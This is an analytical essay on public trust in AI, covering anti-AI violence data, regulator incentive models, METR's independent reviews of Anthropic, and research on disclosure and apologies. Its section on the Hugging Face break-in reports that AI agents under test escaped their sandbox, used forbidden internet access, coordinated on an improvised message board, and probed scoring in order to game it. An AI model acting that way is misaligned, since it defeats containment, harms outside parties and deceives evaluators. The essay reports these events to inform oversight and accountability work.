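Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, argues that the attack on Altman was part of a quiet escalation. But *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) says that no comprehensive global database of such attacks exists and that researchers have misclassified many of them. For example, they have often listed Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as an environmentalist, although he waged a bombing campaign against modern technology from 1978 to 1996.

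The evidence for escalation is mostly a list of incidents. On the night of the Indianapolis shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France, cutting power to arms factories. Earlier in 2026, a group called Vulkangruppe, which had sabotaged Tesla's power supply in 2024, caused a blackout in Berlin. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) starts a timeline with an anarchist arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. These attacks are serious, but someone who cuts power to an arms factory may object to war more than to AI. A list drawn up after a famous attack is also likely to include more new incidents than old ones, because new ones are easier to find.

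Small numbers are another problem. If attacks happened independently and at a steady rate, a count of two would be consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.2 over the same period. Under the same assumptions, eight attacks over two years would split at least as unevenly as two and six about 29% of the time. Copycats make the count even less predictable. Moreno-Gama was reportedly inspired by Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

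A better measure would compare violence with lawful protest, counting both by the same rules. ACLED, an organization that records political violence and demonstrations, is well placed to do this. Its *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports a sharp rise in demonstrations over data centers and violence against one public official in April. If demonstrations increased tenfold while attacks stayed rare, opposition would be growing without becoming more violent. But comparisons need to cover many months. The same overview reports that the number of US demonstrations on all subjects fell 76% from one month to the next.

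### Counting threats and sympathizers

Counts of online threats are weaker evidence. The Soufan Center collected anti-AI posts by hand and with automated tools, and found a "small but growing" number of violent comments. The Counter Extremism Project puts the number of threatening posts in the hundreds. Such counts rise as people post more about AI. If 0.5% of posts are threatening, four times as many posts will contain four times as many threats, even if nobody has become angrier. One person can also write dozens of threats, and software can't reliably tell a plan from a joke. Security companies that sell monitoring have a reason to report high counts, and they seldom publish enough for outsiders to check them.

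To measure how often threats sway decisions, researchers could ask a random sample of local officials each year whether they had received threats over data centers and whether they had changed anything as a result.

Polls on support for violence also need careful interpretation. In a December 2024 Emerson College poll, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing of the UnitedHealthcare executive acceptable, compared with 17% of all voters. That result may not apply to attacks on AI executives. The Soufan Center found messages supporting the attack on Altman, but far fewer than after the UnitedHealthcare killing.

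Careless answers inflate survey estimates of support for violence. In 2022, the political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues published experiments on Americans' support for partisan violence. The median of earlier estimates was 18.5%. When the researchers asked clearer questions and accounted for inattentive respondents, the median fell to 2.9%. If 1% of adults approve of burning down a data center, but 6% of a poll's respondents choose yes or no at random, the poll will show nearly 4% approval. A useful survey would describe a specific crime and check that respondents are paying attention.

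### The Luddites

People often compare opponents of AI to the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811 and destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. The comparison is most useful for the third step, because the Luddites had few lawful remedies. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned unions. In 1809 Parliament repealed old laws that had protected workers in the woollen trade. Most of the workers couldn't vote. In 1812 the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitting trade, and Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

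Americans who oppose AI can vote, sue, strike and organize, and those who fight data centers often win. The Luddites acted in organized groups, with their neighbors' support, against machines that were already lowering their pay, whereas Moreno-Gama allegedly acted to prevent a catastrophe.

Soldiers and hangings had suppressed the Luddites years before unions became legal in 1824, so this history is weak support for the lesson some writers take from it, that reform ends such violence. Opponents of AI now have lawful ways to resist it, and their position would be closer to the Luddites' if governments removed those. A ban on state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025, would remove one.

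### Job loss

Job loss could cause unrest even if people fully trusted AI companies. The strongest historical evidence comes from the Swing riots of 1830, when English farmworkers destroyed threshing machines. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2020 that parishes with more of the machines had more riots. To test whether the machines caused the riots, they compared parishes with different soil. Heavy soil suited wheat, the crop the machines threshed best, so farmers there were more likely to adopt them for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their workers were. The machines did increase rioting, but less where workers could find other jobs.

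More recent history is less alarming. The United States lost nearly six million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010 without a wave of attacks on factories or importers. Unemployment benefits, elections and the gradual pace of the losses may have helped prevent violence. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks AI is changing the economy faster than earlier technologies did while institutions lag behind. If he is right, the 2000s may be a poor guide to how people will react to job losses from AI.

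Neither April attack is evidence that AI job losses cause violence. Moreno-Gama worked part-time at a pizzeria, and the writings that prosecutors cite are about extinction. A case from the same month is closer to violence over work. Federal prosecutors allege that a worker burned down a warehouse in Ontario, California, while complaining about his pay. The fire caused about $500 million in damage. He did not mention AI, so the case doesn't belong in a count of anti-AI attacks, but it suggests how destructive one aggrieved employee could be.

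Distrust could make job loss more dangerous. A laid-off worker who expects the government to help will probably apply for benefits or retraining, while one who expects nothing from it may look for someone to punish. To test this, researchers would have to measure trust before the layoffs, since losing a job can itself make people distrustful. Suppose that 2% of workers who kept their jobs and trust the government approve of sabotage, compared with 4% of those who only lost a job and 4% of those who only distrust the government. If the two effects add up, 6% of workers who lost a job and distrust the government will approve. If 12% approve, that would be evidence that each strengthens the other's effect.

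### Why critics are the wrong suspects

Lubrano warns against treating critics of AI as extremists. Most critics don't advocate violence, and opposition to data centers has largely been peaceful and concerned with social and environmental harms. He thinks ignoring or repressing critics could deepen their grievances and help extremists recruit. The Counter Extremism Project adds that suspecting everyone makes it harder to find the few people who are preparing an attack.

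The arithmetic supports that objection. Suppose that 20 people among the 60 million Americans who lack confidence in both companies and government would attack someone. A screening system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would flag 18 attackers and about 600,000 harmless people. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that analysts look instead for a specific target, the means to attack it and steps towards doing so.

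There is some evidence that repression backfires. The sociologist Dieter Rucht compared movements against nuclear power and found that governments that negotiated early avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed their opponents faced more radical opposition. At Creys-Malville in France in 1977, police killed one protester and injured more than 100. But violent movements also attract harsher policing, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the escalation the police caused. Lubrano's other proposals, such as better protection for researchers and executives and backup power systems, don't require anyone to monitor critics.

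## How to use regulation and independent checks to earn trust

A patient can't test the software that writes her doctor's notes, and her doctor probably can't either. She can still have good reason to trust it if someone else can inspect it and punish the developer when it fails. But then she has to trust the inspector, and most Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI, so a government inspection might not reassure them.

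An inspector deserves trust if it is competent enough to find faults, independent of the companies it inspects, empowered to act on what it finds, and visible enough for the public to learn the results.

Competent AI regulation is expensive. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust AI Regulation?* that public bodies have to compete with developers for the same experts and computing hardware.

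The best evidence on auditor independence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution.

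Without power, competence and independence achieve little. The tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals kept ruling against the debts but could not stop the scheme.

Visible signs of oversight can do harm if no real inspection backs them. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that websites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. The company that issued the seal checked applicants only lightly, so the seal appealed most to sites that needed help appearing trustworthy.

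### A game between users and developers

Suppose a user gains 4 from using a safe AI system, loses 8 from using an unsafe one and gets 0 if she abstains. She can't tell the two apart. If a share *y* of developers are safe, her average gain from using AI is

4*y* − 8(1 − *y*) = 12*y* − 8

which is positive only if *y* is more than two thirds. If half of developers are safe, she loses 2 on average and should abstain, even though half the products would have been good for her.

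An inspector can help her by certifying systems. Suppose half of systems are safe, and the inspector passes all of those but also passes some unsafe ones by mistake.

| Unsafe systems that pass | Certified systems that are safe | User's average gain from a certified system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.0 |
| 25% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 67% | 0 |
| 75% | 57% | −1.1 |

The inspector doesn't have to be perfect, but if it misses more than half of the unsafe systems, the user should ignore its certificate. If she trusts the certificate anyway, she is worse off than if there were no inspector, because without one she would not have used the system.

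Penalties can change how many developers make their systems safe in the first place. Suppose safety costs a developer $5 million and the penalty for selling an unsafe system is $15 million. A developer that cares only about money will choose safety if the chance of getting caught is more than a third. If inspectors recognize only half of the unsafe systems they examine, they have to examine more than two thirds of all systems to have the same effect. A larger penalty can make up for rarer inspections, but only if the developer can pay it and expects the regulator to impose it.

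### When regulators have interests of their own

Regulators also have costs, and they may prefer to save money. Alalawi and colleagues added them to the game as a third player. In the model, users decide whether to trust AI and use it, developers decide whether to pay for safety, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Everyone tends to copy whichever of their peers are doing best. A developer does better by being safe if

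*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

where *u* is the penalty, *x* is the share of users who trust AI, *z* is the share of regulators who enforce the rules and *c* is the cost of safety. The simulations use a penalty of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, so *x* × *z* has to exceed one third. If 80% of regulators enforce the rules, safety pays when half of users trust AI (0.40) but not when 40% do (0.32). Low trust weakens the incentive to be safe because developers pay for safety whether or not anybody uses the product, but pay penalties only if somebody does.

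In the basic version of the model, regulators never enforce the rules for long. They are funded whenever people use AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, so enforcement only costs them money. Raising the penalty for developers doesn't help. If unsafe AI does users more harm than good, as in the game above, the result is the worst one for everyone: unsafe developers, idle regulators and no users.

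One remedy Alalawi and colleagues tried was to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If even unsafe AI was worth using, this could produce a cycle in which regulators cracked down, developers became safe, regulators stopped looking because there was nobody left to catch, and unsafe developers came back. If unsafe AI was harmful, users never came to trust AI.

The other remedy was to let users see each regulator's reputation and refuse to use AI if the regulator was lax, so that a lax regulator lost its funding. When enforcement cost 0.5, compared with funding of 4, the remedy led to trust, enforcement and safe development, even for harmful AI. When enforcement cost 5, more than the funding it protected, the remedy failed. It could even harm users, who then avoided imperfect AI that would still have benefited them.

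So outcomes in the model are better when users are willing to withdraw their trust. *Trust or Check?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a game in which trusting a developer means checking on it less often. If users stop checking completely, companies can shift more and more risk onto them. A regulator can still spare people much of the checking, because looking up its record is far easier than testing an AI system, and journalists, academics and consumer groups can do it for everyone else.

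These results come from a simplified model in which each player has only two options and users can't choose between rival products. The model also doesn't fully capture the race between developers, and Alalawi and colleagues call for testing its predictions against real behavior. Its most useful lesson is probably that a law with heavy penalties may change nothing if the enforcer gets the same budget whether or not it enforces.

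### Would regulation make people trust AI?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents, which the institute ran with the Alan Turing Institute. In the survey, 72% said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Fewer chose procedures for appealing decisions (65%) or more information about how AI was used in a decision (61%). And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm.

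The 72% figure is based on people's predictions of their own feelings, which are often poor. They were imagining a law without knowing what it would contain, who would enforce it or what it would cost. Someone could also become a little more comfortable with AI and still not trust the companies or use their products. Comparing the options is more informative than the 72% figure, because the same people answered about all of them.

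People may also doubt that the government would pass the law they want. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a later poll of 1,928 UK adults in which 89% called independent regulation of AI important, while 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute and argues for stricter rules, but the second figure suggests that a new law may not create trust by itself.

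Experiments are less encouraging than these polls. The closest test of a real law concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. For *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2022), Paul Bauer and colleagues surveyed a panel of Germans around that date and gave information about the law to a random part of the sample. Neither the law's arrival nor the information increased trust in organizations that collect data. Bjorn Kleizen's experiments on safeguards for government AI also found little or no effect.

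Labels have done better. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing they had passed an audit. The label increased both trust and willingness to use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. A label may work better than a law because people see it when deciding whether to use a particular product. But the study measured what people said they would do, and a label might raise trust just as much if the audit were worthless.

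A company that sells AI tools to hospitals could test an outside audit by showing the results to a random half of doctors and recording how often all the doctors use each tool and check its output. The audit would be useful only if the doctors who saw the results used the good tools more and the bad ones less than the others did.

### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

The EU's AI Act tries to create trust in AI by law. It bans a few uses, places heavy requirements on high-risk ones such as hiring and benefit decisions, and places few requirements on most others. Public opinion seems compatible with this approach. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (AlgoSoc, 2025) reports a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents wanted governments to decide when AI is safe and to regulate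 only high-risk systems.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act wrongly equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Lawmakers and experts decide whether a risk is acceptable by weighing harms against benefits for society as a whole, but each person decides for herself whether to trust a system, and her reasons may include who runs it and how that institution has treated her before.

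Suppose a tool that looks for benefit fraud wrongly flags 1% of 500,000 claimants. A regulator might accept these 5,000 false alarms if officials correct them quickly and the tool saves enough money. But a claimant whom the same office has falsely accused before has no reason to trust it, even if she understands the error rate. Laux and colleagues conclude that the EU is overstating what the law can do, and warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

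One reasonable defense of the Act is that inspectors can measure an error rate but can't check a system for everything that might lead somebody to trust it. And if O'Neill is right, the law should aim to make AI trustworthy and leave people to decide whether to trust it. The criticism therefore applies more to the EU's promise to create trust than to the rules themselves. A separate weakness is that the Act lets developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, which gives a skeptical public little evidence to judge by.

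### Independent review of an AI company

Outside review of the leading AI developers is still mostly voluntary. The best-documented case is at Anthropic, which publishes "risk reports" that assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. The three METR reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor edits that didn't change any conclusion.

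The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

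The public could not have learned that last point from Anthropic's own report, but outsiders still can't check it because the examples remain private. A headline about the review that said "Independent experts agree that risk is low" would be accurate, but it would leave out that the reason for the low risk may disappear as the models improve.

METR has since gained much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR published its first results from a high-access assessment on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

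METR got more access, but the public did not get to see more of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This compromise is sensible when the secrets are real, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument, which makes its independence even more important.

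Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. People also move between METR and AI companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains leaving Anthropic for METR. Someone who makes that move knows where to look for problems, but may find it harder to think badly of former colleagues. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule doesn't address social ties.

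METR's published record is evidence against the charge that it is a rubber stamp. Besides the criticisms in its autumn reviews, METR (2026) found in May that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. On the day of the November assessment, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, which was embarrassing for a chief executive who had called for a slowdown.

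The objection about power is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. METR can publish criticism but can't stop a release, as a regulator could. Nobody seems to have measured whether METR's reviews change public trust in Anthropic. The reviews are long and technical, so any effect would probably depend on how journalists report them.

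### Do company-backed rules serve the companies?

Only a law could stop a company from withdrawing an evaluator's access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes such a law for the most advanced AI, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

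Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. Critics on the left had raised a similar worry about Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares publicly, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. These critics want opposite things, though. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, and objects only to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

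Rules can protect established companies because compliance has fixed costs. A cost of $10 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. Exempting small developers solves much of this problem, but a challenger would still face the full cost as it caught up.

The speed limit could help or hurt the leading company, depending on who has to wait. If every developer has to wait at the same time, the leader keeps its lead. If only a developer with a much stronger model has to wait, the leader waits first and its rivals can catch up.

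The strongest evidence for the critics is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, covers the dispute in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's AI. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

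Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly supported safety against its own interests, citing its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its support for SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI, when regulation was politically unpopular. Amodei argues that Anthropic pushes its competitors to act responsibly by doing so itself while it leads the industry. Choices that go against a company's interests are better evidence of good intentions than statements are, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's choice in several cases.

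A company can also have an honest reason to want rules that bind its rivals. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. A developer that wants to slow down may be unable to unless the others do too. Anthropic's conduct fits this account. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that the company already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, far shorter than the wait Amodei suggests for everyone. A skeptic could equally say that 14 days is the longest Anthropic will wait without a law.

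The proposer's motives matter less if other people write and enforce the final rules. Legislators can check whether a bill binds its sponsor at least as tightly as smaller competitors, whether it overrides stricter state laws, and whether the regulator can block a product without the company's cooperation. The draft bill did badly on overriding state laws and, if Calvin was right, on the regulator's power to block products.

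Even a good rule may earn little trust if the public thinks a company wrote it. In the Ada Lovelace survey, more than 75% of respondents wanted the government or independent regulators to oversee AI safety, rather than private companies alone. A survey experiment could measure how much the sponsor affects trust by describing the same bill to everyone but randomly varying whether people are told it came from Anthropic, a consumer organization or a congressional committee.

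## How to disclose AI use and respond to failures

A hospital that uses an AI scribe can tell patients about it, explain how the software works, and admit the mistakes the software has made. Each kind of disclosure affects trust differently, so a study of one is a poor guide to the others.

### Saying that AI was used

People tend to trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this on more than 5,000 people. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed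 it, and it also fell among people who often used AI themselves.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a dismissal notice from its managing director to a coworker. Some of them, chosen at random, also saw that the director had drafted the notice with ChatGPT. Their trust in the director averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82 points, though a second experiment showed the same pattern. People who saw the disclosure also thought the director was less committed to the job and less authentic. A dismissal notice may be close to the worst case because people expect a boss to put some personal effort into it, whereas patients may not care whether their doctor uses AI to write notes.

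Longer disclosures don't seem to solve the problem. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* found that learning about AI use affected news readers more than any explanation of why journalists had used it or whether a human had checked the result.

None of this shows that hiding AI use is better, because people who saw no disclosure probably assumed a human had done the work, and an organization that lets them believe this may get caught. Schilke told Ober that trust falls furthest when a third party reveals the AI use. If trust were 5.0 while nobody knew, 4.2 after disclosure and 3.5 after exposure, hiding would give the higher average score as long as the chance of exposure was below 53% (0.8 / 1.5).

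So an organization that cared only about its trust scores might well hide its AI use. But the trust it kept would depend on a false belief, and a hospital, for example, has many employees who could reveal the AI use to all its patients at once. Schilke and Reimann also expect the trust penalty for disclosure to fade where AI use becomes routine, because disclosure will no longer surprise anyone.

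### Explaining how the AI works

Explanations seem to increase trust in a company that everyone already knows is an AI developer. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade how much they trusted imaginary AI companies. Five statements described each company, and each statement had three versions, giving 243 possible companies. Every participant graded 13 companies for practice and then 27 that counted.

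| What the company does | Compared with | Effect on grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fully explains how its AI works | Explains nothing | +1.82 |
| Selectively explains how its AI works | Explains nothing | +0.87 |
| Considers benefits to society and customers' feedback | Considers neither | +1.52 |
| Follows international standards | Follows only its own | +0.62 |
| Trains its AI on a lot of public data | Uses little public data | +0.43 |
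| Makes AI that handles many complex environments | Makes AI for standard environments only | +0.14 |

The company with the worst version of every statement got an estimated grade of 2.9, and the company with the best version of every statement got 7.4. Full explanations account for about 40% of that gap. When people directly compared companies that each had one strength, they preferred the company that explained its AI 72% of the time.

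The small effect of reliability was measured only among companies whose AI worked at least in standard environments, so it doesn't show how much a failing product would affect trust. When Scharowski and colleagues compared working AIs with failing ones, the difference had a large effect on trust.

Participants also read only that the company provided explanations, without seeing any. This may have suggested that the company had nothing to hide or that experts could check its work. A real explanation might be confusing, or reveal something that people dislike. The sample came from Telegram groups for research volunteers, so it doesn't represent Singapore, let alone countries where people trust AI less.

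These results are compatible with Schilke and Reimann's because people learn different things from the two disclosures. A professor who admits to using AI for grading seems honest, but students also learn that the professor did less of the work than they had assumed. In the Singapore experiment, people knew from the start that the company made AI, so its openness counted in its favor and revealed nothing bad. The studies also measured trust in different parties. Most of Schilke and Reimann's examples concern individuals who used AI in their work, and effort matters more for them than for a developer.

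A hospital could test this account by telling all patients that it uses an AI scribe and giving a randomly chosen half of them a clear explanation of what the software does with recordings. If the account is right, the explanation should raise trust, even if the announcement lowered it.

### Admitting risks and failures

An organization can influence whether people first hear about its failure from the organization itself or from someone else. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 2005 that people considered an organization more credible if it disclosed a crisis before others did.

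Experiments on default options, such as automatic enrollment, suggest the same. In *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, people opted out less often when the organization told them in advance how the default worked. Without that disclosure, they could feel deceived and consider the organization less sincere. A default is much less upsetting than a privacy breach, though, so this is indirect evidence about failures.

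The organization's next steps also matter. Irrational Labs, a consultancy, describes an experiment in which Boston residents used different versions of a city website for reporting problems. A map of recent requests, both open and closed, raised trust in the city government compared with a plain list. Showing the backlog of unresolved requests didn't lower trust. People probably expect a city to have potholes, so they learn little from a backlog. They may react differently when an AI developer reveals an unexpected danger.

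### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Bad news is usually about a definite event, such as an accident, while good news is often only the absence of one. He thought people also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. Distrust then sustains itself, because people who avoid an organization don't see it behave well.

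Slovic's evidence included a study in which 103 students rated how much 45 imaginary news reports would change their trust in the managers of a local nuclear plant. The bad reports had much larger effects than the good ones. The only good report with a substantial effect was about a board of local citizens and environmentalists gaining the legal power to shut the plant down. However, the students were predicting their own reactions, and many may already have disliked nuclear power.

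Later tests support a weaker claim. Poortinga and Pidgeon asked 396 British people in 2004 about events involving genetically modified food. People with clear views mostly interpreted the events to fit those views, so supporters gave good news more weight than they would if bad news always counted for more. Among people in the middle, bad news had a greater effect than good news. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry also depends on how dangerous the technology is and whether the news concerns a specific event or a general policy. Many Americans in Laughlin's survey took no side on whether AI leaders are trustworthy. If they resemble the British people in the middle, a scandal could affect them more than good news would.

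Giving bad news more weight than good news can be reasonable. Suppose honest companies keep 99% of their promises and dishonest ones keep 90%, and a customer thinks a company is equally likely to be either. One kept promise raises the chance that the company is honest from 50% to only 52%, while one broken promise lowers it to 9%. After the broken promise, the company would have to keep about 24 promises in a row to get back to 50%.

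### When an apology works

Failures of ability are different, because success at something hard is strong evidence of skill. Suppose skilled teams solve a hard problem 60% of the time and unskilled teams 5%. If a customer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a team is skilled, a failure lowers that to 30%, but a later success raises it to 83%.

This difference may explain a well-known result on apologies. In 2004, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. The accountant had allegedly misunderstood the tax rules in one version and broken them on purpose in the other. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. An apology suggests that an incompetent person will improve,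 but it confirms that a person accused of dishonesty is dishonest.

Kim and colleagues also found that if evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had apologized regained more trust than people who had denied guilt. Such evidence often emerges about AI companies, because they leave records and have employees who may talk, so denial is risky for a guilty company. Even if the lie succeeds, the company doesn't deserve the trust it regains.

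Replications with machines have had mixed results. In a 2019 study by Sarah Sebo, Priyanka Krishnamurthi and Brian Scassellati, 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. Players were most likely to retaliate when the failure seemed to be one of integrity and the robot denied it. A denial should have worked in that case, but the players had probably seen the robot break its promise. In a later experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After three mistakes, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

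Those experiments test what a machine should say. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2004 experiment with an AI company as the accused, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could describe the same leak of chatbot conversations as either a coding error or a deliberate sale, vary the company's response, and later show some participants evidence of guilt.

Actions may be more persuasive than apologies. Dirks and colleagues reported in 2011 that paying a penalty or accepting outside controls could repair trust if people saw it as a sign of real regret.

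### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them a very difficult cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and no direct internet access, but they found a way to reach the internet.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the attack on July 20. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

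That was quick once OpenAI knew, but its first account left out important earlier observations. OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. More than a month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed that in late May an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They had the affected software rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

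The first account was also incomplete about the agents' motive, describing them as trying to steal the test's solutions. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI was wise to call its July findings preliminary.

METR and Redwood published their 91-page report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and found that some 700 agents had joined the attack. But OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, so their report covers the agents' behavior much more fully than how the company missed the signs in May or handled its disclosure. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for information about the last two. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions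 the company had given the agents.

OpenAI's response has some of the features the research supports. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and admitted that it should have responded to earlier signs. It now requires monitoring of more training and testing, and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In August it was still holding back its largest planned training run, a costly delay.

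It also called the incident a warning "for us and for the world" and said that other companies' models would soon have similar abilities. That may be true, but Kim and colleagues found in a 2006 study that accepting all the blame for a failure of competence repairs trust better than partly blaming outside causes.

People judge a failure as one of competence or integrity depending on why they think it happened. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. People who think OpenAI overlooked a danger will see a lack of ability, and might regain trust if the new monitoring works. Those who think it was in too much of a hurry to take precautions will see a lack of integrity, and would want evidence that OpenAI puts safety first when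 that slows it down.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Integrity became a more pressing question on October 1, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose specific reasons.

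The researchers' accounts are more detailed:

- Korbak said that OpenAI gave a verbal explanation, that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.
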